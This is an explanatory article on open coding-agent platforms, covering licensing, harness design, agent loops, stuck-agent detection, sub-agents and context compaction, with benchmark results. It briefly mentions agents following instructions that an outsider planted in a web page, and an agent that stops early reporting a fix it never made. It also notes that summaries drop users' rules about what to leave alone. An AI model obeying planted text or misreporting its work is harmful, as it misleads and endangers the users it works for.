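# Open platforms for software-development agents: how their design shapes what agents can do and what can go wrong

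## What an open coding-agent platform is

An open coding-agent platform is software that uses a language model to work on a programming project. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. The platform runs the commands and saves the edits that the model writes, then returns the results to the model as input for its next step. A person describes a task in ordinary words, such as fixing a bug or adding a login page, and gets back changed files. "Open" means, roughly, that anyone can read and adapt the platform's source code, though the details differ a good deal between products.

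OpenHands, one of the older platforms, is fairly typical in its aims. It is meant to support agents that write code, use a command line and browse the web, as a human developer does (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

### Agent, harness and platform

The vocabulary is new, and people use it loosely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of 11 such systems and starts from the formula that a model and a harness together make an agent. "Harness" here covers all the software around the model, including the instructions the model receives, the loop that calls it repeatedly, the tools, the handling of memory and the safety checks. Some researchers prefer "scaffold", including Rombaut (2026) in *Inside the Scaffold*, a comparison of 13 open-source agents. The two words are close enough to treat as synonyms.

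A harness is a finished program that a programmer works inside, whereas a programming framework such as LangChain is a library that a programmer imports to build an agent. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven systems, totaling roughly four million lines of code, and found no general-purpose agent framework in the running code of any of them; the developers had written their own loops. The distinction is becoming less clear, because LangChain now ships its own harness and OpenHands offers its harness as a Python library.

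"Harness" is also the usual name for the software that scores benchmarks. An evaluation harness runs a complete agent on a fixed set of tasks and checks the answers, while an agent harness wraps only the model.

A platform is a harness together with the places it can run, its user interfaces and its extensions. OpenHands had become a clear example by December 2026. Its Agent Server runs the agent and its tools, its Automation Server starts jobs on a schedule or in response to events, and a workspace called Agent Canvas lets a person manage several conversations at once. Users can run all this on their own machine or use a hosted version. They can also replace OpenHands' own agent with a competitor's, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

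Barbaste and colleagues argue that coding harnesses in general changed from tools into platforms in the first half of 2026. They point to plugin marketplaces, features that import a user's sessions and settings from a rival product, and controls for company administrators. They also describe Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released in June 2026. It works a layer above the harness, coordinating eleven vendors' harnesses, and has no editing loop of its own.

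### What "open" covers

People call a platform open because its source is public, because its licence lets others reuse the code, or because users can pick any model. A product can have one of these properties and lack the others.

Some of OpenHands' source code is public but not openly licensed. Most of the code carries the MIT licence, but the directory containing the enterprise server has a different one. OpenHands states that this licence is not open source and limits use without a commercial licence to 30 days per calendar year. The developers advise users to check the licence of each repository (a project's store of code) separately. Claude Code is less open. Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program, and although a snapshot of its source circulated after an exposure in March 2026, access to leaked code does not give anyone the right to reuse it.

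The main code of the other platforms in the table below carries either the MIT or the Apache 2.0 licence. Both are permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the code on light conditions, mainly keeping the original notices. OpenAI publishes Codex CLI under Apache 2.0, as does the goose project with its code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists OpenCode, Pi and mini-SWE-agent under MIT.

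A permissive licence does not guarantee a choice of models. OpenCode's developers cite independence from any one model company as a main difference from Claude Code, and OpenCode also works with models on the user's own computer. Codex CLI has an equally permissive licence, but Barbaste and colleagues list OpenAI as its model provider. They list Google as the provider for Gemini CLI, while most of the independent projects support many providers.

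A permissive licence keeps an agent's code available but doesn't guarantee access to the model service behind it, as users of Gemini CLI found in 2026 when Google wound down most public use of the program. Google announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) that from 18 June the program would stop serving free users and subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans. Business customers with the right licences and holders of paid API keys (credentials for billing a program's use of a model) kept access. The replacement, Antigravity CLI, is proprietary, and FOSS Force (2026), a news site about free software, described the change as Google abandoning an open-source tool. Gemini CLI's code remains under Apache 2.0, so others can still build on it, as the Chinese company Alibaba has done with Qwen Code.

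### From research projects to products

Two projects from 2024 shaped much of what followed. John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues presented SWE-agent at the NeurIPS conference and argued for an "agent-computer interface", meaning file viewers and editing commands designed for a language model instead of a person. OpenDevin began in March 2024, inspired by Devin, a commercial "AI software engineer" from the company Cognition. Its contributors soon renamed it OpenHands. When Wang and colleagues described the project, it had more than 188 contributors and built-in support for 15 benchmarks. Developers at the payments company Block made the first commit to another project, Goose, in August 2024.

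Command-line agents arrived in 2025. They run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so they can work directly with the user's own files and programs. OpenAI (2025) made its first commit to Codex CLI on 16 April, the OpenCode repository followed two weeks later, and Google released Gemini CLI that summer. In June, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, an attempt to find out how little software an agent needs.

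Pi came from a similar impatience with large harnesses. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) complained of libraries that worked badly with self-hosted models, especially when calling tools, and wrote a harness from scratch. OpenClaw, first published under another name in November 2025, moved the agent from the terminal into messaging apps.

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), with Goose among its founding projects. Neale (2026) reported in *goose repo and site migrating to aaif* that the code moved from Block to the new foundation the following April. Hermes, from the AI lab Nous Research, had about 212,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within five months of its release, and OpenCode had about 184,000, according to a July 2026 count by Barbaste and colleagues. Stars are bookmarks, so they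 measure attention better than use.

| Platform | Maintainer | Main licence | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | OpenHands (formerly All Hands AI) | MIT, except the enterprise directory | Running and automating coding agents, locally or hosted |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | MIT | Interactive coding with any model, in a terminal or desktop app |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | Coding in a local terminal with OpenAI's models |
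| Gemini CLI | Google | Apache 2.0 | Terminal coding with Google's models; now for business licences and paid API keys |
| Goose | Agentic AI Foundation | Apache 2.0 | General tasks on the user's machine, coding included |
| Pi | earendil-works (Mario Zechner) | MIT | A small core that users extend themselves |
| Hermes | Nous Research | MIT | A long-running agent for coding and personal tasks, with memory across sessions |
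| OpenClaw | OpenClaw Foundation | MIT | A personal assistant in messaging apps |
| mini-SWE-agent | The SWE-agent team | MIT | Research baselines and benchmark runs |

Unlike the other platforms in the table, OpenClaw had no code-editing tool of its own in the version that Barbaste and colleagues examined. It passed coding jobs to other agents through plugins. The table includes it because it uses the same kinds of extension as the coding agents and raises many of the same security questions.

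### The seven parts of a harness

The developers of these products all had to settle the same design questions, however different the products look. Barbaste and colleagues divide the harness into seven parts and record the simplest and most elaborate versions they found of each.

- The agent loop alternates between calling the model and carrying out what it requests, and it determines when to stop. In mini-SWE-agent this is a plain repeating loop. OpenHands builds it around a permanent log of every event and can run several actions in parallel.
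- Model integration assembles the prompt and handles the different formats that model companies use. It also covers caching, which avoids paying full price for the same text twice.
- Tools define what the agent can do. Mini-SWE-agent offers only a shell, the program that runs typed commands, while Claude Code has 43 separate tools.
- Memory and context management rations the limited amount of text a model can read at one step. Mini-SWE-agent simply keeps the whole history. Codex CLI goes as far as having agents maintain notes that carry over from one session to the next.
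- Safety and permissions cover which actions run at once, which need a person's approval and which the harness blocks, along with any isolation from the rest of the computer. The range runs from a cap on cost and steps to Codex CLI's combination of written rules, a second model that reviews requests, and a sandbox from the operating system.
- Orchestration lets one agent start and coordinate others. Aider, an early command-line tool, leaves this out on purpose.
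- Extensibility lets users add abilities through settings, skills, plugins and connections to outside services. Pi takes this furthest, since nearly everything beyond its small core is an extension.

The user interface and the stored record of each session sit alongside these seven, and several of the parts depend on them.

This list shows where the engineering goes, but an agent doesn't need all of it to succeed. Mini-SWE-agent leaves out orchestration and covers the rest in very little code, yet its reported SWE-bench Verified results are in the same range as those of far larger systems. SWE-agent's *The minimal AI software engineering agent* applies the well-known figure of 100 lines to the central agent class, and the environment, model connection and run script require more code. Codex CLI, by contrast, has 1.1 million lines. Barbaste and colleagues attribute most of the extra code in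 commercial systems to safety, user experience and extensions. For instance, about three-fifths of OpenCode's source consists of its terminal, web and desktop clients and its developer kit.

### Two common benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, which software engineers reviewed to remove faulty tasks. It scores an agent by running each project's tests on the agent's fix. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested*, the highest result by mid-2026 was 95.0 percent, which the testing company Vals AI measured for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

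Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests agents on realistic coding tasks that they must complete through a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode that divides work among several agents, has the highest score, 91.9 percent, in R&D World's chart *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026).

Scores this high leave little room to tell the best systems apart. CodingFleet's *AI coding progress tracker* (2026) also notes that OpenAI considers SWE-bench Verified contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on the tasks or their solutions. Developers have moved on to harder tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the top model in its comparison scored 49.1 percent on one of them, FrontierCode 2.0.

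A benchmark score also depends on more than the model. The chart from R&D World lists two results for Claude Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 84.3 and 88.0 percent, one from OpenAI's reporting and one from Anthropic's run with mini-SWE-agent. Rombaut declined to rank agents by benchmark because a score combines the effects of the model, the harness, the prompt and incidental settings such as step limits.

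A benchmark score also depends on which tasks count as successes. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two other Claude models as fallbacks for requests it refused. The score drops to 79.0 percent if the tasks that needed a fallback count as failures.

### Access and harm

To fix a bug, an agent must read the project, change files and run the tests, which means running whatever programs the project contains. The agent may misjudge its task and delete the wrong folder, or it may follow an instruction that an outsider planted in a web page. In either case, the damage can spread to anything the agent's commands can reach.

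OpenCode's two built-in modes illustrate the tradeoff between capability and safety. The default mode, "build", has full access for development work. "Plan" mode blocks file edits by default and requires approval before running a shell command. This makes it safer for exploring an unfamiliar project, but by default it cannot apply a fix.

OpenHands has moved along the same scale. In the design that Wang and colleagues described in 2024, every session ran inside a container, an isolated environment with access only to a folder the user had chosen to share. The current Agent Canvas runs on the user's own machine by default, with a container as one of the alternatives. This makes it easier to get started, but OpenHands' *agent-canvas* warns that an agent running directly on the machine has full access to its file system. Pi's developers leave safeguards to the user. Pi's *There are many agent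 harnesses but this one is yours* lists permission prompts among the features they chose not to build, and recommends that anyone who wants protection use a container or build their own approval step.

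## How the agent loop turns model output into actions

The design of the agent loop affects when a person can step in, what survives a crash and how a failing run ends.

### One step of the loop

The OpenHands harness, for example, works in steps that each contain at most one model call, according to the project's *Agent* documentation page.

A step normally starts with the harness building a prompt from its standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's task and the session so far. Models keep no memory of their own between calls, so each call must include all of this again. If the history has grown too long, compaction shortens it before it goes into the prompt.

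The model then returns either an ordinary message or one or more tool calls. A tool call names a tool and gives its arguments, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data. For models that can't produce tool calls in this form, OpenHands describes the tools in the prompt and searches the reply for text that fits a set pattern (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*).

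Before running a tool, the harness checks the arguments against the tool's definition. If a required file name is missing, for instance, the harness rejects the request and reports the error to the model, which can correct it in the next step. A request can pass this check and still be wrong. Barbaste and colleagues point out that a reply may hit its length limit partway through a tool call, yet yield arguments that look valid. Pi therefore runs none of the tool calls in a truncated reply.

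OpenHands then applies the approval policy. If an action needs a person's consent, OpenHands stores it, marks the conversation as waiting and ends the step. Once the person agrees, the next step runs the stored action without calling the model again. If the person refuses, the refusal goes into the history as an observation, and the model can propose something else.

Then the harness runs the tool. When a reply contains several tool calls, running them together may be faster, but two simultaneous edits to one file could overwrite each other. OpenHands prevents this by locking the file, terminal or browser that each call uses, so that only calls needing the same one must run one at a time, though its default limit is one call at a time. Gemini CLI runs calls in parallel but runs file edits in sequence, and the model can mark any call to wait for the one before it.

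The harness adds whatever the tool returns, including any error message, to the history as the observation, then either continues or stops. In most of the systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, a reply without tool calls ends the run. The model therefore usually determines when the work is finished, and it can be wrong. As a partial safeguard, Hermes rejects the model's final answer and runs another round if the agent has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the code works.

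### A small bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop's software fails whenever a price contains a comma. The invented run below shows how an agent with only a shell might fix the bug.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the function: `grep -rn "def parse_price" .` | `./shop/prices.py:3:def parse_price(text):` |
| 2 | Read the file: `cat shop/prices.py` | The function contains one line, `return float(text)` |
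| 3 | Reproduce the bug: `python -c "from shop.prices import parse_price; print(parse_price('1,200'))"` | `ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,200'` |
| 4 | Remove commas before converting: `sed -i 's/float(text)/float(text.replace(",", ""))/' shop/prices.py` | No output; exit code 0, the usual sign of success |
| 5 | Repeat the command from step 3, then run the project's tests with `pytest` | `1200.0`, then `9 passed` |
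| 6 | Print the harness's completion marker | The harness ends the run |

The model knows the project only through these observations. In step 4, the editing command `sed` reports success even if it finds nothing to replace, so the exit code doesn't prove that the file changed. That evidence comes in step 5, and an agent that stopped after step 4 could report a fix it had never made.

The prompt also grows with every step. By step 6, it includes all five earlier actions and their results. If the file in step 2 had been thousands of lines long, those lines would have stayed in every later prompt, and the user would have paid for them each time, though often at a reduced price because of caching.

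### A short loop and a full event log

In outline, mini-SWE-agent would handle a run like this with the following loop:

```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat:
    stop if the run has reached a cost or step limit
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    for each command in reply:
        run the command
        stop if its output begins with the completion marker
        add its output to history
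```

In the 2025 version of mini-swe-agent that Gulati (2025) describes in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, the loop continues after two kinds of error: a badly formatted reply and a command that exceeds its time limit. In each case, the loop adds an error message to the history and the model gets another try. The run ends when it reaches a cost or step limit, or when the completion marker appears.

Each command runs in a new process, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next. The mini-swe-agent developers consider this independence a major source of stability. It also makes it easy to isolate commands by replacing the function that runs them locally with one that runs them in a container. The history is exactly what the model reads, which helps with debugging and collecting training data.

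OpenHands separates the record of a session from the text it sends to the model. Its event log stores every message, action and observation as an entry that the program never alters. For each model call, the harness builds a view of the log that omits internal events, such as a user pausing the agent, and replaces older parts with summaries where necessary, while the originals remain on disk.

The log also lets the harness recover from a crash. If a user turns on saving, the harness writes each event to its own file and keeps changing values, such as whether the agent is running or waiting, in a separate file. After a crash, it loads these files, rebuilds the conversation and looks for actions that have no matching observation. It doesn't rerun the old commands. If the process died halfway through a command, the log shows the request but not how much of it took effect.

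Other developers chose something in between. Rombaut found that Aider overwrites older messages with summaries, while Codex CLI keeps both an append-only file and a database and lets users undo steps. OpenCode also uses its message history as a list of pending work. It stores a sub-agent that has yet to start as an entry in that history, so the loop can still run it after a restart.

### Five loop primitives

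The cycle of action and observation in the bug fix is one of five patterns, or "loop primitives", that Rombaut identified in the source code of 13 agents:

- **ReAct**, short for reasoning and acting, is the basic cycle. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Seven of the 13 agents use it as their main structure.
- **Generate-test-repair** makes checking part of the harness. After each edit, Aider can run a code checker and the project's tests itself, and it returns any failures to the model, by default up to three times. In the bug fix above, testing happened only because the model asked for it.
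- **Plan-execute** separates planning from editing. In the plan mode of Mistral Vibe, the coding agent from the French company Mistral, the plan itself is the only file the model can write, and a review step comes before the model regains access to the rest.
- **Multi-attempt retry** starts the whole task again. SWE-agent can make several complete attempts, each with a different model if the user wishes, and have a reviewer model pick the best.
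- **Tree search** explores alternatives from points partway through a run. Moatless Tools, a research agent, scores each branch from -100 to +100 and uses the scores to decide where to look next.

Tree search needs a way to return to an earlier state of the project. Moatless Tools keeps its file changes in memory, so starting a new branch takes little work. DARS-Agent, another research system, resets its container and reruns every command up to the branching point, which takes longer the deeper that point is in the tree.

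Eleven of the 13 agents combine several of these primitives. The other two are mini-SWE-agent, which uses only ReAct, and Agentless, which runs a fixed sequence of stages with no agent loop. Agentless asks the model for 20 independent fixes by default and selects one by majority vote.

Rombaut thinks this suggests that ReAct alone is typically not enough. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the study examined code and didn't measure results. Developers may add a retry or a planning stage because it fixes failures they have seen, or because users expect one. Mini-SWE-agent's benchmark scores suggest that plain ReAct is enough for many well-specified bug fixes, at least with a strong model. The scores are weaker evidence about long or vague tasks, where a plan that a person can correct early seems more likely to help.

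### Limits and stuck agents

A loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tools may run forever. A model can run the same failing test repeatedly, or alternate between two edits that undo each other, and each round costs money. Rombaut cites research by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which failed runs were 12 to 82 percent longer than successful ones. A limit on steps or cost therefore saves money mostly on runs that were going badly, though a low limit will also stop some slow runs that would have succeeded.

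The platforms differ a lot in how much they leave to the model. The table draws mainly on Barbaste and colleagues' July 2026 audit.

| Platform | Limit on a run | Response to repetition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Configurable number of steps | Checks for five patterns |
| mini-SWE-agent | Steps, cost and elapsed time | Stops after several badly formatted replies in a row |
| Gemini CLI | 100 turns by default | Stops after five identical tool calls; after 30 turns, a model also checks for loops |
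| Hermes | 90 steps by default | Warns the model after two identical failures; a hard stop after eight is off by default |
| OpenCode | None by default | Asks the user after three identical tool calls in a row |
| Pi | None | None |

The missing limits in Pi are deliberate, and the audit found no stuck detector in Codex CLI either. By contrast, version 2.4 of Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest harness, added a time limit and a cap on malformed replies.

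OpenHands has the most detailed rules for detecting a stuck agent. Its detector checks the history since the user's last message and flags an action that gives the same result four times, an action that fails three times, or three agent messages in a row without progress. It also flags two actions that alternate for six cycles, and repeated errors from a full context window. Developers can change the thresholds.

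Rules like these take little compute, but they detect only repetition. They may flag an agent that is just waiting for a slow build and checking it every minute, and they miss one that tries a new bad idea at every step. Gemini CLI tries to catch the second case by using a model to check for loops, which requires extra model calls. OpenCode asks the user, which avoids stopping useful work but depends on somebody being there to answer.

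An agent can reach a limit without losing its work. Hermes gives the model one last call to summarize what it has done. According to Nous Research's documentation, the harness also adds hints to the conversation as the model nears the end of its budget. When the model reaches a limit set by the user, OpenCode tells it that it can no longer use tools.

### Delegating to sub-agents

An agent can also hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which runs its own loop with its own history. This keeps long searches out of the main agent's context window and lets several sub-agents work at once. Five of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study can start sub-agents explicitly.

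In Codex CLI, the model manages sub-agents through tools for starting them, sending them messages, waiting for them and closing them. A new sub-agent can receive the full history or only the last few turns. The harness limits how deep delegation can go and removes these tools at the lowest level so that agents can't keep creating more agents.

OpenCode restricts what each sub-agent can do according to its role. Its "explore" agent can read files and run shell commands but by default has no editing tools. This prevents some accidental changes, although a shell command can still alter a file.

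OpenHands treats delegation as an ordinary tool. The main agent starts one or more sub-agents, which share its model settings and workspace, and waits until all of them finish. Wang and colleagues list coordination between several agents as a limitation that needs further design. The sub-agents have separate histories, but two of them can still change the same file for different reasons, so the safest jobs to delegate are probably searches and edits to clearly separate parts of a project.

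Sub-agents can also multiply the cost of a run. Hermes counts the steps of the main agent and its sub-agents toward one shared limit, so delegation doesn't get around it. Barbaste and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic in which a system with parallel sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on an internal evaluation and used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. That system did research, though, and research questions probably split into independent parts more easily than most code changes do.

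### Why OpenHands rebuilt its loop

OpenHands' developers adopted the event log and single-process loop described above after running a different design, V0, for about 18 months. V0 ran the agent in one process and its tools in another, inside a container. This protected the user's computer, but the two processes had to keep their records of the session consistent. If one crashed while the other continued, their states could diverge and corrupt the session. On shared servers, one user's agent could exhaust the available resources by opening many web pages with large screenshots, crashing other users' agents.

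The separation also made V0 hard to extend. When users wanted tools to run directly on their own machines, the developers had to write second versions of existing tools and of the code for MCP, the standard for connecting outside tools. V0 also had more than 140 configuration fields in about 2,800 lines of code, and the command-line, web and GitHub versions each modified them in their own way. Two runs with the same parameters could behave differently.

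The new version, V1, runs the agent and its tools in one process by default. Users who want a sandbox can run both in the same container. The program checks the descriptions of the agent, its model and its tools when it creates them, and can't change them afterwards. Everything that does change is kept in a single conversation record, which includes the event log. For example, if a user loosens the approval policy halfway through a session, the change goes into that record.

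The recorded events give developers one place to look when a session goes wrong and let the harness rebuild a session from disk. Wang and colleagues call this "deterministic replay", though the term applies only to the recorded events, since a model given the same history again may answer differently.

#### Fewer errors in production

V0 and V1 served users side by side for 15 days. Wang and colleagues, who were evaluating their own product, compared the two versions' errors in the production logs, excluding failures at the model companies.

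| Errors per 1,000 conversations | V0 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as failed connections between processes | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| Errors in the logic of the new software kit | Not applicable | 29.7 |
| All system-attributable errors | 78.0 | 30.0 |

Most of V0's errors came from communication between the conversation manager and the separate process that ran the tools. Per 1,000 conversations, 43.0 errors came from failed authentication between the two, 18.8 from attempts to use the tool process before it was ready, and 3.1 from connection failures and timeouts. Another 8.2 per 1,000 fall outside the infrastructure category, and the paper doesn't break them down.

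V1 no longer needs that connection, so it is unsurprising that these errors disappeared. Its own errors came mainly from a bug in compaction, which the developers have since fixed. The bug arose while they were adding support for extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, and after the model provider had introduced new rules about the order and form of messages.

The overall drop of 61 percent is large, and the detailed causes make it believable that the redesign was responsible for much of it. But the paper doesn't report the number of conversations or how users were assigned to a version, so differences between the two groups could have affected the totals. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of each part of the redesign. Moving the agent and tools into one process explains why the connection errors disappeared, but the benefit of immutable components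 and a single state record, though reasonable on engineering grounds, wasn't measured separately.

#### Similar scores, with one exception

Wang and colleagues also ran both versions on SWE-bench Verified with the same models. With Claude Sonnet 4, V0 and V1 each solved 68.0 percent of the tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, V0 solved 64.6 percent and V1 solved 72.8 percent, a difference of 41 tasks out of 500.

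The equal scores suggest that the new loop and event log made the agent no better or worse at fixing bugs. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain with Sonnet 4.5 to extended thinking, which V1 supported and V0 didn't. That is plausible, but running V1 with extended thinking turned off would have tested it better. If they are right, the new design helped indirectly, by making a new model feature easier to adopt. Extended thinking also led to most of V1's errors during the rollout.

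#### The cost of keeping a log

Saving every event adds very little delay. Wang and colleagues replayed the data from 433 benchmark conversations, containing 39,870 events, through V1's storage code. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, while a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. The median conversation took up 380 kilobytes on disk.

Crash recovery took a median of 7.4 milliseconds. For the longest conversation, with 358 events, the paper's table lists 32.1 milliseconds, although its text puts the maximum below 20. A user wouldn't notice even the longer delay. An agent that works for days could produce a much longer log than any in this sample, but storage grew in proportion to the number of events. Recovery would also have to be hundreds of times slower to take as long as a slow model call.

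## How a long session is shortened to fit what the model can read

A session log on disk can grow for days without much trouble, but the prompt can't, because the model rereads it at every step and has a fixed context window. Long sessions therefore become more expensive and run into the window's limit. A harness can reduce the cost without doing anything about the limit.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

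Suppose the harness starts with a preamble of S tokens (its instructions, the tool descriptions and the task), and each step adds k tokens of commands and results. The first step sends S tokens, the second sends S + k, the third S + 2k, and so on. Over n steps the total input is:

nS + kn(n − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With S = 10,000, k = 2,000 and n = 50, the run sends 2.95 million input tokens, although the last prompt contains only 108,000. A 100-step run sends 10.9 million, nearly four times as many.

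Model companies use prompt caching to avoid repeating computation. They store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with the same text. Codex CLI resends its whole history at every step, so the total data it sends grows quadratically over a session. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the model's computation grows only linearly while the cache works. Vaughan (2026) reports savings of up to 90 percent on input tokens in *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI*.

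If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the 50-step run costs as much as about 392,000 uncached tokens. About 284,000 of those come from rereading old text, so caching reduces the part of the cost that grows with the square of the number of steps but doesn't remove it.

The cache is also easy to break, since it needs an exact match from the first token onward. Switching models or changing the list of tools partway through a session causes a miss. An early version of Codex's MCP support also caused misses because it listed the tools in an inconsistent order. When a user changes the approval mode, Codex now adds a message at the end of the history and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

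Cached tokens still count toward the context window, so the example run would fill a 128,000-token window at about its 60th step.

### Trimming, summarizing or doing nothing

Mini-SWE-agent does not shorten the history, so the model loses no information. However, Rombaut found that the agent crashes when the history outgrows the context window. This matters less than it used to, because with a window of a million tokens, the example run could continue for nearly 500 steps.

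Trimming old tool results is the next simplest option. Test logs and file listings take up much space and often go out of date quickly. OpenCode's optional pruning protects the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older output with a short placeholder, provided this frees at least 20,000 tokens. The command that produced the output stays in the context, so the model can run it again. However, the model may not rerun it when it needs the output, and the project may have changed since.

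Trimming leaves the user's messages unchanged and needs no extra model call. It also seems to work about as well as summarizing on ordinary bug fixes. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared the two in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and found that they had similar solve rates but trimming cost less. Another rule-based method, *CliffCompaction* (2026), matched the success rates of keeping the full history on the same benchmark, with thresholds of only 32,000 and 16,000 tokens, and halved costs on Terminal-Bench 2.0. However, trimming at every step keeps changing the start of the prompt, which prevents the cache from being reused, so SWE-agent has a setting that trims in batches.

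In most production harnesses, a model summarizes the work so far when the history passes a threshold, and the session continues from that summary plus some recent messages. The details below come mainly from the July 2026 audit by Barbaste and colleagues, who found this approach in seven of their eleven systems and a closely related one in OpenHands.

| Platform | When it summarizes | What it keeps word for word |
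|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | At 50% of the model's token limit | The latest 30% of the history |
| Hermes | At about 50% of the window | The first three messages and a recent stretch |
| Pi | 16,384 tokens before the window is full | About 20,000 recent tokens |
| OpenCode | Near the model's input limit | The last two user turns |
| OpenHands | After a set number of events or tokens | Recent events |

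Hermes' choice protects a rule the user gives at the start, but not one given halfway through. Gemini CLI, at least in the version Rombaut studied, prompts the model after each summary to check whether anything critical is missing. Codex CLI uses an OpenAI service that returns part of the compacted history encrypted. Users can't read that part, so they can't easily check whether an instruction has survived.

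### OpenHands' condensation and the halved bill

In OpenHands, each summary is an entry in the event log that lists which events to omit and what text to put in their place. A developer can therefore undo the condensation or see exactly what the model was given at any step. But the model still receives only the summary, so it can miss whatever the summary left out.

*OpenHands Context Condensensation for More Efficient AI Agents* (Smith, 2025; the misspelling is in the original) claims that condensation cuts costs by up to half. OpenHands tested its condenser against its earlier agent on a subset of SWE-bench Verified. Once condensation began, the average API cost per turn settled at less than half the earlier agent's. The agent with condensation solved 54 percent of the tasks and the earlier agent solved 53 percent, a difference too small to call an improvement.

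The saving is per turn and starts only after the history passes the threshold, so a short session saves nothing. The later paper by Wang and colleagues on the OpenHands software kit cites Smith's test as showing a reduction in "API costs" and leaves out "per-turn". Total costs should still fall over a long session, because 100 steps send 4 million tokens instead of 10.9 million if condensation holds the average prompt at 40,000 tokens. Smith also notes that waiting for a threshold lets the harness benefit from the cache between condensations.

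### A test with a very small window

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on trimming. Lewis ran one harness, Yuj, in two configurations with the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The context window was 20,480 tokens, and each attempt had a limit of 480 seconds.

The control sent the full history and stopped when it no longer fit. The treatment changed three things:

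- Once the prompt reached half the window, the harness shortened older tool results. The newest four stayed whole. Older ones kept their beginning and end, with a length limit that halved as their age doubled. In one run, the model saw 512 characters of a 26,684-character result.
- A detector looked for repeated failures, or repeated reading without an edit, and told the model to try something else.
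- Safeguards corrected the form of test commands, blocked forbidden commands and cut oversized setup output.

Lewis measured both complete solutions and partial progress, which is the share of target tests that each patch made pass. Target tests are those that failed before the fix and should pass after it. The table also includes two comparisons on the same tasks with larger windows.

| Window, in tokens | Mean share of target tests fixed | Complete solutions out of 169 |
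|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 28% → 49% | 43 → 72 |
| 43,008 | 54% → 60% | 76 → 87 |
| 262,144 | 69% → 69% | 102 → 101 |

In the smallest window, the treatment solved 34 tasks that the control did not, and the control solved 5 that the treatment did not. The same settings also helped three other models at that window size. Devstral, for instance, went from 22 complete solutions to 53. With a 49,152-token window on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Qwen3.6 went from solving 31 of 316 tasks to solving 72.

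The gain mostly disappears in the widest window because fewer than 1 percent of tasks reached the limit there. In the small window, control runs often ran out of room while the agent was still reading the code, and the treatment let it keep working. Treated runs there used about twice as many prompt tokens in total (80.7 million against 37.8 million). On one benchmark, FeatureBench, the treated runs made more partial progress even in the wide window, but both configurations completed five tasks.

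Lewis didn't test the three changes separately, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Shortening happened in 140 of the 169 small-window runs, the command safeguards acted in 117, and the harness responded to a stall in only 31, which suggests that the stall detector mattered least. Each configuration also had only one run per task, the models were open-weight models compressed to four bits, and Lewis had chosen the settings partly from earlier runs on the same benchmark families. The result is good evidence for trimming on a small local model. For a hosted model with a million-token window, it suggests that trimming would make little difference to bug fixes of this size.

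### What a summary leaves out

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much longer tasks, such as reproducing a research paper. They built five compaction methods into OpenCode and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same throughout. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the paper task at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 or more.

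No method clearly beat the default of having the model summarize its own work. Using the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43, but made no clear difference to Opus. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult didn't help either, and an agent will only search that file if it has some sign that information is missing.

Salle and colleagues think the scores hold up because the agent's progress is saved on disk, where the agent can reread it. But a user's rules often exist only in the conversation. One of their benchmarks asks the agent to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the model was explicitly prompted to include constraints. Each summary is based on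 the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Results ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Opus to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The pattern was similar in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. Summaries lost 6 percent of the user's feature requirements but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone.

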